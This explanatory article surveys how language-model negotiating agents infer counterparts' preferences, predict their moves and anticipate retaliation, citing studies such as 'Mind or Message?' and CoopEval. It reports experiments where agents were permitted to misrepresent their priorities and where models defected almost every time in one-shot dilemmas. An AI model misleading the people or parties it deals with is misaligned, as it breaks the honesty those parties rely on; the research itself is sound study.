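# How negotiating language model agents model each other: beliefs, reputation and the expectation of retaliation

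## What a negotiating agent needs to know about its counterpart

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose what to do next, then acts by sending messages or operating other software. A large language model is a system that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of it. Researchers have set such agents to haggle over prices, settle job offers and divide up goods. The agent's counterpart is the other party, which may be a second language model, a simpler program or a person. To bargain well, the agent needs a counterpart model, which is an estimate of what the other side wants, what it will do next, and how it will respond if the agent breaks an agreement.

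*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model combined with a profile that fixes its role, a memory, a way of planning and a way of acting. The conversation so far sits in the context window, the text that the model reads before each reply. Facts in that window shape the replies in the current session but don't change the model itself, so they are lost when the session ends. An agent can retaliate for what a counterpart did in an earlier session only if its designer has added a store of past experience.

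### How an agent negotiates

In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiate over five issues, each with five possible levels. Before every turn, an agent reads the public list of issues, a private table of the points it earns at each level, the lowest total it should accept, and the transcript so far. It replies with a message, a proposed package covering all five issues, and a decision on whether to accept the current offer. The deal closes when one side accepts.

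Many designs also give the agent a private scratchpad, where it can reason before it writes to its counterpart. The prompt in *MASTraceBench* (2026) requires the agent to work out three numbers before every decision: its payoff from the current proposal, the most it could possibly get, and its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), which is what it gets if no deal is made. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also gives some of its agents two extra modules. One tracks the counterpart's perspective and likely preferences, and the other turns that record into goals and tactics for the round.

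In PieArena, the BATNA is a fixed private number. In MASTraceBench, whoever rejects a proposal makes the next one, and both sides get zero if the rounds run out. Until the last round, the value of rejecting a proposal depends on what the counterpart would accept next, so an agent has to guess this to work out even its own fallback.

Zhu and colleagues define party $i$'s surplus from a deal $\omega$ as $s_i(\omega) = u_i(\omega) - b_i$, where $u_i(\omega)$ is the deal's value to that party and $b_i$ is the value of its BATNA. The total pie is $P(\omega) = s_1(\omega) + s_2(\omega)$, and party $i$'s share is $s_i(\omega)/P(\omega)$. A deal's efficiency is its pie divided by the largest pie any deal could give.

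Suppose a buyer gets up to 70 points from fast delivery and up to 30 from a low price, while the supplier gets up to 70 from a high price and up to 30 from slow delivery. Each has a BATNA of 30. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points, a surplus of 20, and the pie is 40. If the buyer takes the delivery date it wants and the supplier takes the price it wants, each gets 70 and the pie is 80. The even split looks fair but loses half the available surplus. The better deal lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which neither side can gain without the other losing, and the parties find it only if at least one of them learns that the other ranks the issues differently.

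Negotiating agents sometimes want the same outcome but still have to discover that they do. In the negotiation game in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), each of two agents has 100 points randomly spread across five issues and sees only its own scores. Both agents' score tables rank the first option highest on every issue, so the same package is best for both. But each agent reads a warning in its instructions that the other party's preferences are likely to oppose its own, and an agent that believes the warning has little reason to look for that package.

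### Theory of mind and its orders

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to another agent, such as a negotiating counterpart, and to use them to explain or predict what it does. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assuming such states makes it possible to predict behaviour. In their experiment, an adult chimpanzee watched videotapes of a person with a problem, such as being locked in a cage or shivering beside a broken heater. It then chose among photographs and consistently picked the one that showed a solution, such as a key for the cage. Premack and Woodruff thought they could explain this by assuming that the chimpanzee understood what the person was trying to do.

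*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) defines orders of theory of mind by what an agent can reason about. A zero-order buyer considers only behaviour, such as the supplier turning down two low offers. A first-order buyer also considers what the supplier wants or believes, and might conclude that the supplier cares most about price. A second-order buyer can also consider what the supplier thinks the buyer wants. It might reason that the supplier keeps offering small discounts instead of faster delivery because the supplier believes the buyer also cares most about price.

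Second-order theory of mind matters in bargaining because every offer also reveals something about the party that makes it. De Weerd and colleagues tested this with programs, not language models, that traded coloured chips to cross a board without knowing each other's destination. First-order theory of mind helped the programs only a little, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal because it let them consider how their own offers would reveal their interests. They chose negotiation because the two sides cooperate to increase the total gain and compete over how to divide it.

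Researchers number the orders of belief differently. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use "first-order belief" for an estimate of how often an opponent has chosen each move. De Weerd and colleagues assign order zero to an agent that learns from its counterpart's behaviour without modelling the counterpart's mind.

### Preferences, moves and responses to violations

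An agent may be right about a counterpart's preferences and wrong about its next move, since a party that badly wants a deal may still bluff. Further offers and refusals during the talks give the agent evidence about both. It is harder to learn how the counterpart would respond to a violation (an act that breaks an agreement or a shared rule), because nobody sees that response as long as everyone keeps the agreement.

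The counterpart's response to a broken promise does not always matter. For example, a supplier that promised high-grade parts but is considering cheaper ones will not be harmed by the buyer's anger if the two will never deal again, the buyer tells nobody and no court will hear the case. Retaliation, a harmful response by the wronged party, requires a later opportunity to respond and a memory of the violation. An enforcer such as a court or a mediator can substitute for both by making the violator worse off, even when the parties are strangers who will not meet again.

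In most bargaining experiments, agents can't break a deal or retaliate against a counterpart that does. In PieArena, for example, software converts the agreed terms directly into payoffs. Such experiments can test what an agent believes about preferences and offers, but not its expectations of retaliation.

It is fairly clear that most agents defect when defection has no consequences. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model configurations in several social dilemmas, games in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. When the agents played only once and nothing enforced cooperation, the recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning) defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which cooperated in about half its decisions,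 though in one game it defected roughly 80% of the time.

### The games that researchers use

The multi-issue bargaining described above tests whether an agent can find out what its counterpart wants. In the ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer to divide a sum, and the other either accepts it or refuses and leaves both with nothing. A responder that cares only about its own payoff should accept any amount above zero, so a generous offer suggests that the proposer either values fairness or expects the responder to refuse a low one. The last round in MASTraceBench has the same structure.

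The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a promise that each side is tempted to break. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and researchers who run game experiments call defection a violation. Tewolde and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
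| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the counterpart does. The player gets 3 instead of 2 if the counterpart cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the counterpart defects. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

When a game is repeated, defecting in one round can affect how the counterpart plays later, provided that the players do not know which round is the last. In a known final round, defection cannot be punished later, so both players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid this by ending the game at random. In CoopEval, each round is followed by another with probability 0.8, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Whether the fear of losing cooperation in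 later rounds outweighs the gain from one defection depends on that probability and on how the counterpart retaliates.

A counterpart's strategy determines how it retaliates, and two strategies serve as reference points. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so a player that defects once and then returns to cooperation soon has a cooperative partner again. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but it never cooperates again after the other player defects once. The two behave identically against a player that has never defected, so an agent that has always cooperated may have no evidence of which one it faces, even after many rounds.

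With more than two players, retaliation is harder to aim at one of them. In the public goods game, each player either keeps its money or pays it into a common pot, which grows and is split equally among all players. In CoopEval's three-player version, each player starts with 1 unit, and each unit in the pot pays half a unit to every player. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. A lone free-rider gets 2 while the two contributors get 1 each, and if nobody contributes, everyone stays at 1. A contributor who retaliates by withholding money also hurts the other contributor. Some experiments therefore add costly punishment, which lets a player pay to reduce one particular violator's payoff.

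Agents face both bargaining and temptation when they negotiate a contract and then have to carry it out. During the negotiation, an agent needs to know what terms its counterpart will accept. Once the contract is in force, either side can do less than it promised, so the agent also needs to know how its counterpart will respond to a breach. An agent that anticipates this second stage may want different terms, such as payment on delivery or a penalty clause.

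Agents can also use what they learn about a counterpart beyond a single deal. A trust score is one agent's private numerical rating of another's reliability. Reputation is what the agents in a group believe about one agent's past conduct, including conduct they did not see, and it spreads through gossip or public reviews. If a supplier cheats a buyer, that buyer's trust score for the supplier falls at once, but the supplier's reputation suffers only when the buyer tells others or someone publishes the record. The supplier may then lose business with firms it never cheated.

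### Do the tests measure a model of minds?

Researchers have disputed for several years whether language models have theory of mind, mostly over how the models handle short stories. In a false-belief task, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The reader has to say where the character will look for it, and the right answer is the original place. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of experiments in which Michal Kosinski used forty such stories. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them from scratch so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

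Tomer Ullman answered that small changes to the test make the models fail. In a familiar version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief to the character. The sceptical reading is that the model had learned how such stories usually end. A milder reading is that it failed because it was trained only on text and had no experience of seeing through transparent objects.

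Newer models are more robust, though not uniformly so. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave the standard false-belief stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The only error was Grok-3-mini's, on a second-order story. They also wrote new stories with seven kinds of alteration modelled on Ullman's. The models handled five kinds fairly well, but only GPT-5 scored any points on the sixth and no model scored any on the seventh. In one of these failures, Claude labelled the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary and gave the classic answer, which was wrong. De Haan and colleagues think the catch is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. They attribute the overall progress to more reliable searching for the right answer, and doubt that it reflects a new kind of reasoning about minds.

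Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that in two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, success on false-belief tasks grew with model size and amount of training. But verbs such as "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even when the character's belief was true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on balanced tests built from questions that could not have been in the training text.

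Negotiation can test this without relying on familiar stories. The experimenter generates both payoff tables and so knows the counterpart's true priorities in advance, while the agent has to infer them from a new conversation in which it takes part. Li and colleagues' set-up has only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible packages, so a computer can calculate what each is worth to both sides and measure exactly how much value a deal left unclaimed.

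An agent can be right about its counterpart's priorities for the wrong reason. If the two sides happen to want similar things, an agent that assumes everyone shares its priorities will look perceptive. Li and colleagues found that an agent's stated beliefs about its counterpart shift with the agent's own stake. An experimenter who knows the payoffs can check whether an agent is assuming shared priorities by comparing its answers about counterparts who resemble it with its answers about counterparts who do not.

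An agent may also fail to use what it knows about its counterpart. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to it. Story tests measure only the literal kind, because the agent never has to act on its answers. In a negotiation, the experimenter can ask the agent what its counterpart wants, check the answer against the hidden table, and see whether the agent's next offer uses that knowledge.

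## Inferring what the counterpart wants

Negotiators' offers reveal something about their preferences because they have to choose what to give up. Suppose a supplier opens with a high price and a late delivery date, then lowers the price several times but keeps the same date. The buyer can reasonably guess that the date matters more to the supplier than the price. Computer scientists call this opponent modelling, and they were writing programs for it by the 1990s. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) sorted the techniques into a taxonomy well before language models could infer preferences this way.

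### Counting concessions

Most of these programs assume that a party adds up its payoff issue by issue:

$$U(o) = \sum_i W_i V_i(o)$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight of issue $i$, and the weights add up to 1. $V_i(o)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the party likes what offer $o$ gives it on that issue. The opponent model has to estimate both.

The simplest way to estimate how much a counterpart cares about each issue is to count how often that issue stays the same from one of its offers to the next. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule of this kind by van Krimpen and colleagues. Each time an issue stays the same, the rule adds $1 - t$ to that issue's score, where $t$ is the fraction of the available time that has passed. Dividing each score by the total gives the estimated weights.

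Suppose the supplier makes five offers, at times 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It keeps the same delivery date until the last offer, so the date scores 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8. It changes its price in every offer except the last, so the price scores only 0.2. The estimated weights are 0.9 for the date and 0.1 for the price. To score the options within an issue, the rule divides the number of times each one appears by the count of the most frequent one.

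All this assumes that parties only propose deals they would accept and that they concede as the deadline gets closer. If the supplier never changes its offer, every issue gets the same score and the buyer learns nothing about the supplier's priorities. The rule also misreads a supplier that holds out early on an issue it doesn't care about in order to trade it away later. A later program called Scientist scores issues more cautiously. It compares blocks of offers instead of single pairs, and raises an issue's score only if the counterpart held firm on that issue while conceding overall.

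### Updating by Bayes' rule

Counting produces one estimate and no measure of how far to trust it. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, took a different approach, in which the program keeps a list of candidate preference profiles. Each profile is a complete guess at the counterpart's weights and scores, and each has a probability. When an offer $d$ arrives, the program updates the probability of every profile $h$:

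$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Take a buyer with only two candidate profiles for its supplier, "cares most about the date" and "cares most about the price", which it thinks equally likely. The supplier now concedes on price. The buyer reckons that a supplier of the first kind would do this with probability 0.7, and one of the second kind with probability 0.2. The probability of the first profile becomes

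$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.35}{0.45} \approx 0.78$$

A second price concession, with the same two likelihoods, would raise it to about 0.92.

The values 0.7 and 0.2 are the buyer's assumptions about how suppliers bargain. If the buyer thought a price-minded supplier would concede on price half the time, perhaps to show goodwill, the same concession would raise the probability of the first profile only to 0.58.

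Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, get their likelihoods from an assumed pattern of concession. At each round $t$ they suppose that the counterpart aims for a deal worth $u'(t)$ to it, a target that falls as the talks go on. An offer then supports the profiles under which it would be worth about that much:

$$P(d_t \mid h) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{U}(d_t; h) - u'(t))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

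$\hat{U}(d_t; h)$ is the offer's value to the counterpart if profile $h$ is true, and $\sigma$ sets how much deviation from the target the model allows. If the target at this stage is 85 points, an offer worth 90 under one profile and 50 under another favours the first, because a counterpart with the second profile would be conceding far too much this early.

The list of profiles grows quickly as issues are added. Three issues can be ranked by importance in 6 ways, five in 120 and eight in 40,320, so programs for larger negotiations have to approximate.

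### Language models against the older methods

Kuru and colleagues gave the same task to eight language models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The offers came from 60 negotiations between four conventional programs, in five scenarios with a limit of 20 rounds. Each model received one side's offers and the time left when each was made, then filled in a full set of weights and scores. Covering both sides of every negotiation gave 120 inference tasks.

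To grade an answer, Kuru and colleagues ranked every possible deal by its estimated value to the counterpart and calculated the correlation between this ranking and the true one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Scenario | Best language model | Van Krimpen's rule | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Holiday | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
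| Fruit | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.76 (o4-mini) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Island | 0.85 (Grok 3) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally do better than the classical methods in most scenarios. That seems a little generous, because the table reports the best of eight models in each row, and nobody could know in advance which model that would be. Averaged over the five scenarios, van Krimpen's rule scores 0.78, slightly more than any single language model (o4-mini comes closest, at 0.76).

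The rule leads because of its results in Island, where the two sides' interests conflict most. Kuru and colleagues suggest that in such a scenario a few issues carry most of the value and the programs bargain in a formulaic way, so repetition alone reveals their priorities. The language models compare better with the rule when estimating how much a deal is worth than when ranking deals. In Car, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates had a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for van Krimpen's rule and 0.21 for Scientist.

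The prompt also included the assumptions behind the counting rules, namely that early offers show what a party really wants and that issues on which it often changes its offer matter less to it. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can apply these assumptions to about ten or twenty offers without special training. It doesn't show that the model would use them without being given them, or how it would perform against a counterpart that bluffs.

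### Adding what the counterpart says

Language models can also use the conversation around the offers, which the counting rules ignore. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark for this. It uses dialogues in which two people, playing neighbours at a campsite, divide up packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, a model had to answer questions about what each person wanted, what each thought the other wanted, and what they intended by a particular remark.

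One of the dialogues shows why a negotiator's words alone aren't enough to infer what they want. A camper says they really need food, and proposes taking all three packages of firewood, two of food and one of water. In the next round they ask for one less package of food and the same amount of firewood and water. The benchmark's human annotators had ranked food as this camper's top priority, but moved firewood above it after the second proposal.

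Chan and colleagues found that the models of the time did significantly worse than people, even when prompted to reason step by step. The result is now mostly of historical interest. The test is also limited because its answer key records how annotators read the dialogue so far. A model could get full marks by reading it the same way, even if the camper's private ranking was different.

Konishi and colleagues combined evidence from remarks and offers. In their system, GPT-4.1 turns each remark into a record, such as "prefers" plus the name of an issue. The probability of that record under a given profile is the issue's share of the total weight. The program multiplies this probability by the likelihood of the offer, treating the remark and the offer as independent once the profile is fixed.

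Suppose that price has a weight of 0.2 in the first profile and 0.6 in the second, and the supplier who conceded on price also says that price is what it cares about. The probability that it cares most about the date then drops from 0.78 to 0.54. That one remark cancels nearly everything the concession revealed. Konishi and colleagues assume that such remarks are broadly truthful, and they leave bluffing for later work.

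The method was tested on a negotiation in which six parties plan a sports facility and only 3 of the 720 possible deals are acceptable to everyone. Each version ran 500 times, and every agent used GPT-4.1. All six parties agreed in 62% of runs when all the agents used the combined method, compared with 56% with a Bayesian model that used only the offers and 37% when the agents made no explicit estimates.

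Asking GPT-4.1 to guess the others' scores directly reduced agreement to 32%, lower than with no estimates. This is odd because the guesses were about as accurate on average as the combined method's. Their mean squared error was 163, compared with 159 for the combined method and 189 for the offers-only model. Konishi and colleagues suspect that the combined method did better because its errors were more even across the five counterparts, but that difference is small, so the explanation needs more evidence.

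Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, use the campsite dialogues to test how accurately a model can state its uncertainty about what a camper wants. Each camper has one of six possible rankings of the three goods. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scores how well the dialogue fits each ranking, and Bayes' rule turns the scores into six probabilities. Cui and Lin grade these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth. It is 0 for certainty in the right ranking, about 0.139 for calling all six equally likely, and 0.333 for certainty in a wrong ranking.

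On 1,054 turns from 150 held-out dialogues, this system scored 0.085, where lower is better. A second 8-billion-parameter model, trained to write out the probabilities itself, scored 0.114. A 70-billion-parameter model with only a prompt scored 0.194, which is worse than the score from giving every option equal probability.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger model. Cui and Lin sampled five answers from it and used each ranking's share of the votes as that ranking's probability, so five matching wrong answers counted as complete certainty. But a negotiator that acted on those answers would still have made the same mistake. The small model that wrote out its own probabilities was also overconfident. The ranking it rated most likely was right on 52% of turns, while its average confidence was about 73%.

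It is debatable how much of this is Bayesian. When Cui and Lin had the model score one remark at a time, as a strict update requires, the results were worse than the uniform guess at every setting they tried. So the model rereads the whole dialogue at each turn, and an early remark counts again every time. The language model seems to do most of the weighing of evidence, and Bayes' rule mainly keeps the answer in the form of probabilities.

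### The "Mind or Message?" audit

In all of those experiments except Konishi's, the language model read negotiations it had taken no part in. *Mind or Message?*, an audit by Li and colleagues that appeared in September 2026, had agents negotiate and then tested what they had learned about each other. Li and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios, each about a job offer or a supplier contract, and ran each one four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. The four runs covered both ways of assigning the two models to the two roles, each with instructions to be truthful about their priorities and with instructions that allowed them to misrepresent those priorities. Li and colleagues say that the agents came from two model families but don't name them, so we can't tell how strong the models were.

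Each scenario had five issues. Two mattered more to one side than to the other, which made a trade worthwhile. The sides wanted opposite things on a third issue and the same outcome on a fourth, and the fifth mattered little to either. The two sides always had different top priorities.

Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and gave a single reader model 2,880 probes, nine versions of the question for each of the 320 negotiator seats. Most probes asked for the counterpart's top priority, a full ranking and set of weights, any compatible issues, the counterpart's reservation value (the lowest total it should accept) and the reader's confidence. Because the transcript stayed the same, a consistent difference between the answers to two versions had to come from what Li and colleagues had changed around it.

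In the basic version, the reader took the position of one negotiator and saw that negotiator's payoff table. It named the counterpart's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick from the five issues. Its ranking of all five issues correlated with the true ranking at 0.49. It recognised the compatible issue as compatible in only 36.9% of cases.

Its estimates of the counterpart's reservation value were off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. That error is surprisingly large because Li and colleagues set both sides' reservation values at 30% of the maximum score, so an agent that assumed its counterpart's value was similar to its own should have come much closer.

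The estimates seem to have been too high nearly every time. When a probe described the counterpart as senior, the average estimate rose by 1.10 points and the average error rose by 1.09, which could hardly happen if many estimates had been too low. An agent with this bias will think its counterpart is closer to walking away than it is, and may concede more than necessary.

The reader's confidence did not help identify these errors. It stayed between 0.35 and 0.65, and averaged 0.537 when the inferred top priority was right and 0.520 when it was wrong.

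### Missing a shared interest

The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Li and colleagues judged the deals against a package drawn at random from those that both sides would accept.

| | The agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

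Only the difference in joint value is statistically reliable. On the other two measures the agents did no better than chance, although the compatible issue should have been the easiest part of the deal. Both sides wanted the same outcome on that issue, so either could have proposed it and the other would have had no reason to object. When the agents agree on a different outcome, at least one of them has probably treated the issue as a bargaining chip and offered a concession its counterpart didn't want.

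Human negotiators tend to assume that their interests conflict even where they agree, which psychologists call the incompatibility bias. Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie described it in 1990. The agents' results look similar, but their cause is less certain, because an agent that offers a compromise on every issue would also miss the shared interest, even if it believed nothing in particular about its counterpart.

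Deception explains little of the loss. The agents wasted 19.5% of the joint value when they were instructed to be truthful and 21.6% when they were free to mislead, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Egocentric projection

A negotiator who can't tell what the other side wants may assume it wants the same things the negotiator does. Psychologists call this egocentric projection. It is hard to detect in an ordinary negotiation because an agent's own payoffs also affect its moves, which in turn affect its counterpart's replies.

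Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the transcript to an outside reader with its own payoff table. In the mirror version, the reader's table had the same weights as that of the party it was judging, and in the inverse version the reader's interests were the opposite of that party's. Both readers had the same evidence, so a reader that relied only on the transcript would do equally well in either version.

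The mirror reader named the right top priority 66.6% of the time and the inverse reader 51.6%, a gap of 15.0 points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). The gap was between 13.8 and 17.5 points whichever model negotiated in each seat, so it doesn't depend on which model wrote the transcript. It might still be specific to the one model that answered all the probes.

Other irrelevant details affected the model's inferences much less than its own stake did. Rewriting the counterpart's messages in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one, with the same offers, raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.5%. Calling the counterpart senior or junior did not change how often the model identified the counterpart's top priority.

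An agent that projects its own preferences onto its counterpart will be right when the two want similar things, so Li and colleagues recommend that tests report accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones.

Taking part in the negotiation didn't help either. A reader in a negotiator's role identified the counterpart's top priority 51.2% of the time, about the same as the 53.8% for an outside reader that had a stake of its own but not the mirror or inverse table. The model could apparently get everything it knew about the counterpart from the transcript alone.

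### Beliefs about the counterpart's beliefs

In the ninth version of the probe, the reader had to say what the counterpart believed about its own top priority. Its answer matched what the counterpart had reported 72.5% of the time, but those reports were correct only 51.2% of the time. For example, a supplier might correctly predict that the buyer thinks it cares most about price, when it really cares most about the date.

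The reader must have predicted a good number of its counterpart's mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones. If it had assumed that the counterpart could see the reader's real priority, and so always named that priority, it would have matched the counterpart's belief 51.2% of the time, which is how often the belief was correct.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than they infer the preferences behind it. Both sides see the same transcript, so each can work out what impression it gives, even if that impression is false. This is plausible, but the 72.5% figure probably overstates the agents' skill. The same model answered every probe, including those asked from the counterpart's position, so it was in effect predicting its own reading of the same text. Two different models might agree less often.

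### How much of this is real inference?

The best evidence that the model infers what its counterpart wants comes from cases where projecting its own priorities would give the wrong answer. The two negotiators never shared a top priority, so a reader placed in one negotiator's seat would have been wrong every time if it had assumed the other's top priority matched its own. It was right 51.2% of the time. The inverse reader did just as well, although its own interests would have suggested the wrong answer. Projection seems to bias the model's inference without replacing it.

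It is less clear how deep the inference goes. In half of the negotiations the agents were told to describe their priorities truthfully, so a reader could beat 20% by repeating what the counterpart had said. The deals offer some independent support, since the agents saved 3.7 percentage points more of the joint value than a random acceptable package would have. But two agents could do that without modelling each other if each insisted on its own top priorities and conceded the rest.

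If knowing the counterpart's preferences helps, agents that inferred them more accurately should have made better deals. Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by accuracy. Agents in the more accurate half captured the compatible issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% in the other half, but lost almost as much joint value overall (20.0% against 21.3%). Li and colleagues measured accuracy only after the talks ended, so some of the transcripts may have been clearer, which would have made it easier both to reach a deal and to infer preferences.

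## Predicting the counterpart's next move

A seller may know that a buyer cares most about price without knowing which prices the buyer will accept. Suppose an item costs the seller 40, and the seller is considering asking for 60, 70 or 80. The seller simulates the buyer's reply to each price many times and counts how often the simulated buyer accepts. If a refusal would end the talks, the expected profits are as follows.

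| Asking price | Profit if the buyer accepts | Simulated acceptance | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

Asking 70 is the seller's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given its belief about what the buyer will do. But if the real buyer accepts 70 only 40% of the time, asking 70 earns 12 on average. The simulation then leaves the seller worse off, since it would have earned 18 by skipping the simulation and cautiously asking for 60.

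A forecasting error does harm only when it makes the wrong action look best. Asking 70 is better than asking 60 as long as the buyer accepts 70 more than 60% of the time, so a small overestimate of that chance would not have mattered. Asking 70 would also still be best if the buyer's true chance of accepting 80 were 0.4 instead of 0.2.

### Prompting for a forecast

The simplest way to get a forecast is to add an instruction to the prompt, after the rules and the history, to predict the counterpart's move before choosing one's own. With a first-order prompt, a seller agent predicts what the buyer will do or what it wants. With a second-order prompt, the seller also predicts what the buyer expects the seller to do. It might then reason that the buyer will refuse 70 because the buyer expects the price to drop to 60.

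Between August and October 2025, Sohail and colleagues tested a prompt that has the agent predict its counterpart's move before choosing its own. In each of 150 rounds, the agent played an employee choosing whether to work or shirk, while a program that adapted to the agent's choices played an employer choosing whether to inspect. With the prompt, the mean payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek's chat model and from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, earned 26.6 without the prompt. Both GPT-5 without the prompt and GPT-4.1 with it earned about as much as human participants.

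Better forecasts explain only part of these gains. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices more accurately than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance. Gemini did significantly worse than chance, and its payoff still rose by more than half. Without the prompt, DeepSeek worked in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, and an adaptive employer soon starts inspecting a worker who almost always shirks. Asking for a prediction seems to have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

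A benefit is harder to find in the ultimatum game. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents divide $10, with up to five rounds of proposals instead of the usual one. They gave each agent a greedy, fair or selfless character and one of five prompts. They asked for no reasoning in the first prompt and step-by-step reasoning in the second. In the other three, they asked the agent to consider its own beliefs, desires and intentions, its counterpart's, or both. They ran ten games for every combination with each of six models, for a total of 2,700 games. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

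The study recorded the agents' payouts but compared the prompts mainly by how closely agents matched the shares expected of people with each character, such as at least 70% for a greedy proposer. That score does not show whether the agents predicted each other well or earned more. Thinking about the counterpart brought proposers 0.16 closer to the human norm than step-by-step reasoning did, but using no reasoning brought them 0.14 closer. When agents decided whether to accept an offer, the prompt about both sides' beliefs did best and the one without reasoning did worst. Yadav and colleagues then reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between games with the same set-up, and most of the differences between prompts disappeared.

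Some designers add more structure. In Kostka and Chudziak (2026), *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts, whose health falls when supplies run short. The agents cooperate and don't bargain, but each still has to guess where the others will go. One optional module prompts the agent to state those guesses. Another follows the belief-desire-intention model, which separates what an agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it plans to do. A symbolic solver, a program that tests statements against formal rules, checks the agent's account of its own situation for contradictions, and the agent gets up to three attempts to fix them.

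Kostka and Chudziak ran five models with neither module, with each one alone, and with both. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the districts healthy in every set-up, so the modules had little room to help. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than GPT-4o throughout, and GPT-4o-mini was usually in between. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it had only the guesses about others, and its results varied widely between set-ups. Weaker models often guessed wrong and coordinated badly as a result. The solver cannot prevent this, because a belief can be consistent with everything else an agent believes and still be false. For example, an agent may believe that the medical agent is heading for district 3 when it is going to district 2.

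### Level-k reasoning

When both sides are predicting each other, the reasoning could go on forever. Level-k reasoning stops it after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player ignores the other side, a level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player gives the best response to a level-1 player. In general,

$$a^{(k)} = BR\left(a^{(k-1)}\right)$$

where $a^{(k)}$ is the action of a level-$k$ player and $BR$ is the best response to the action in brackets.

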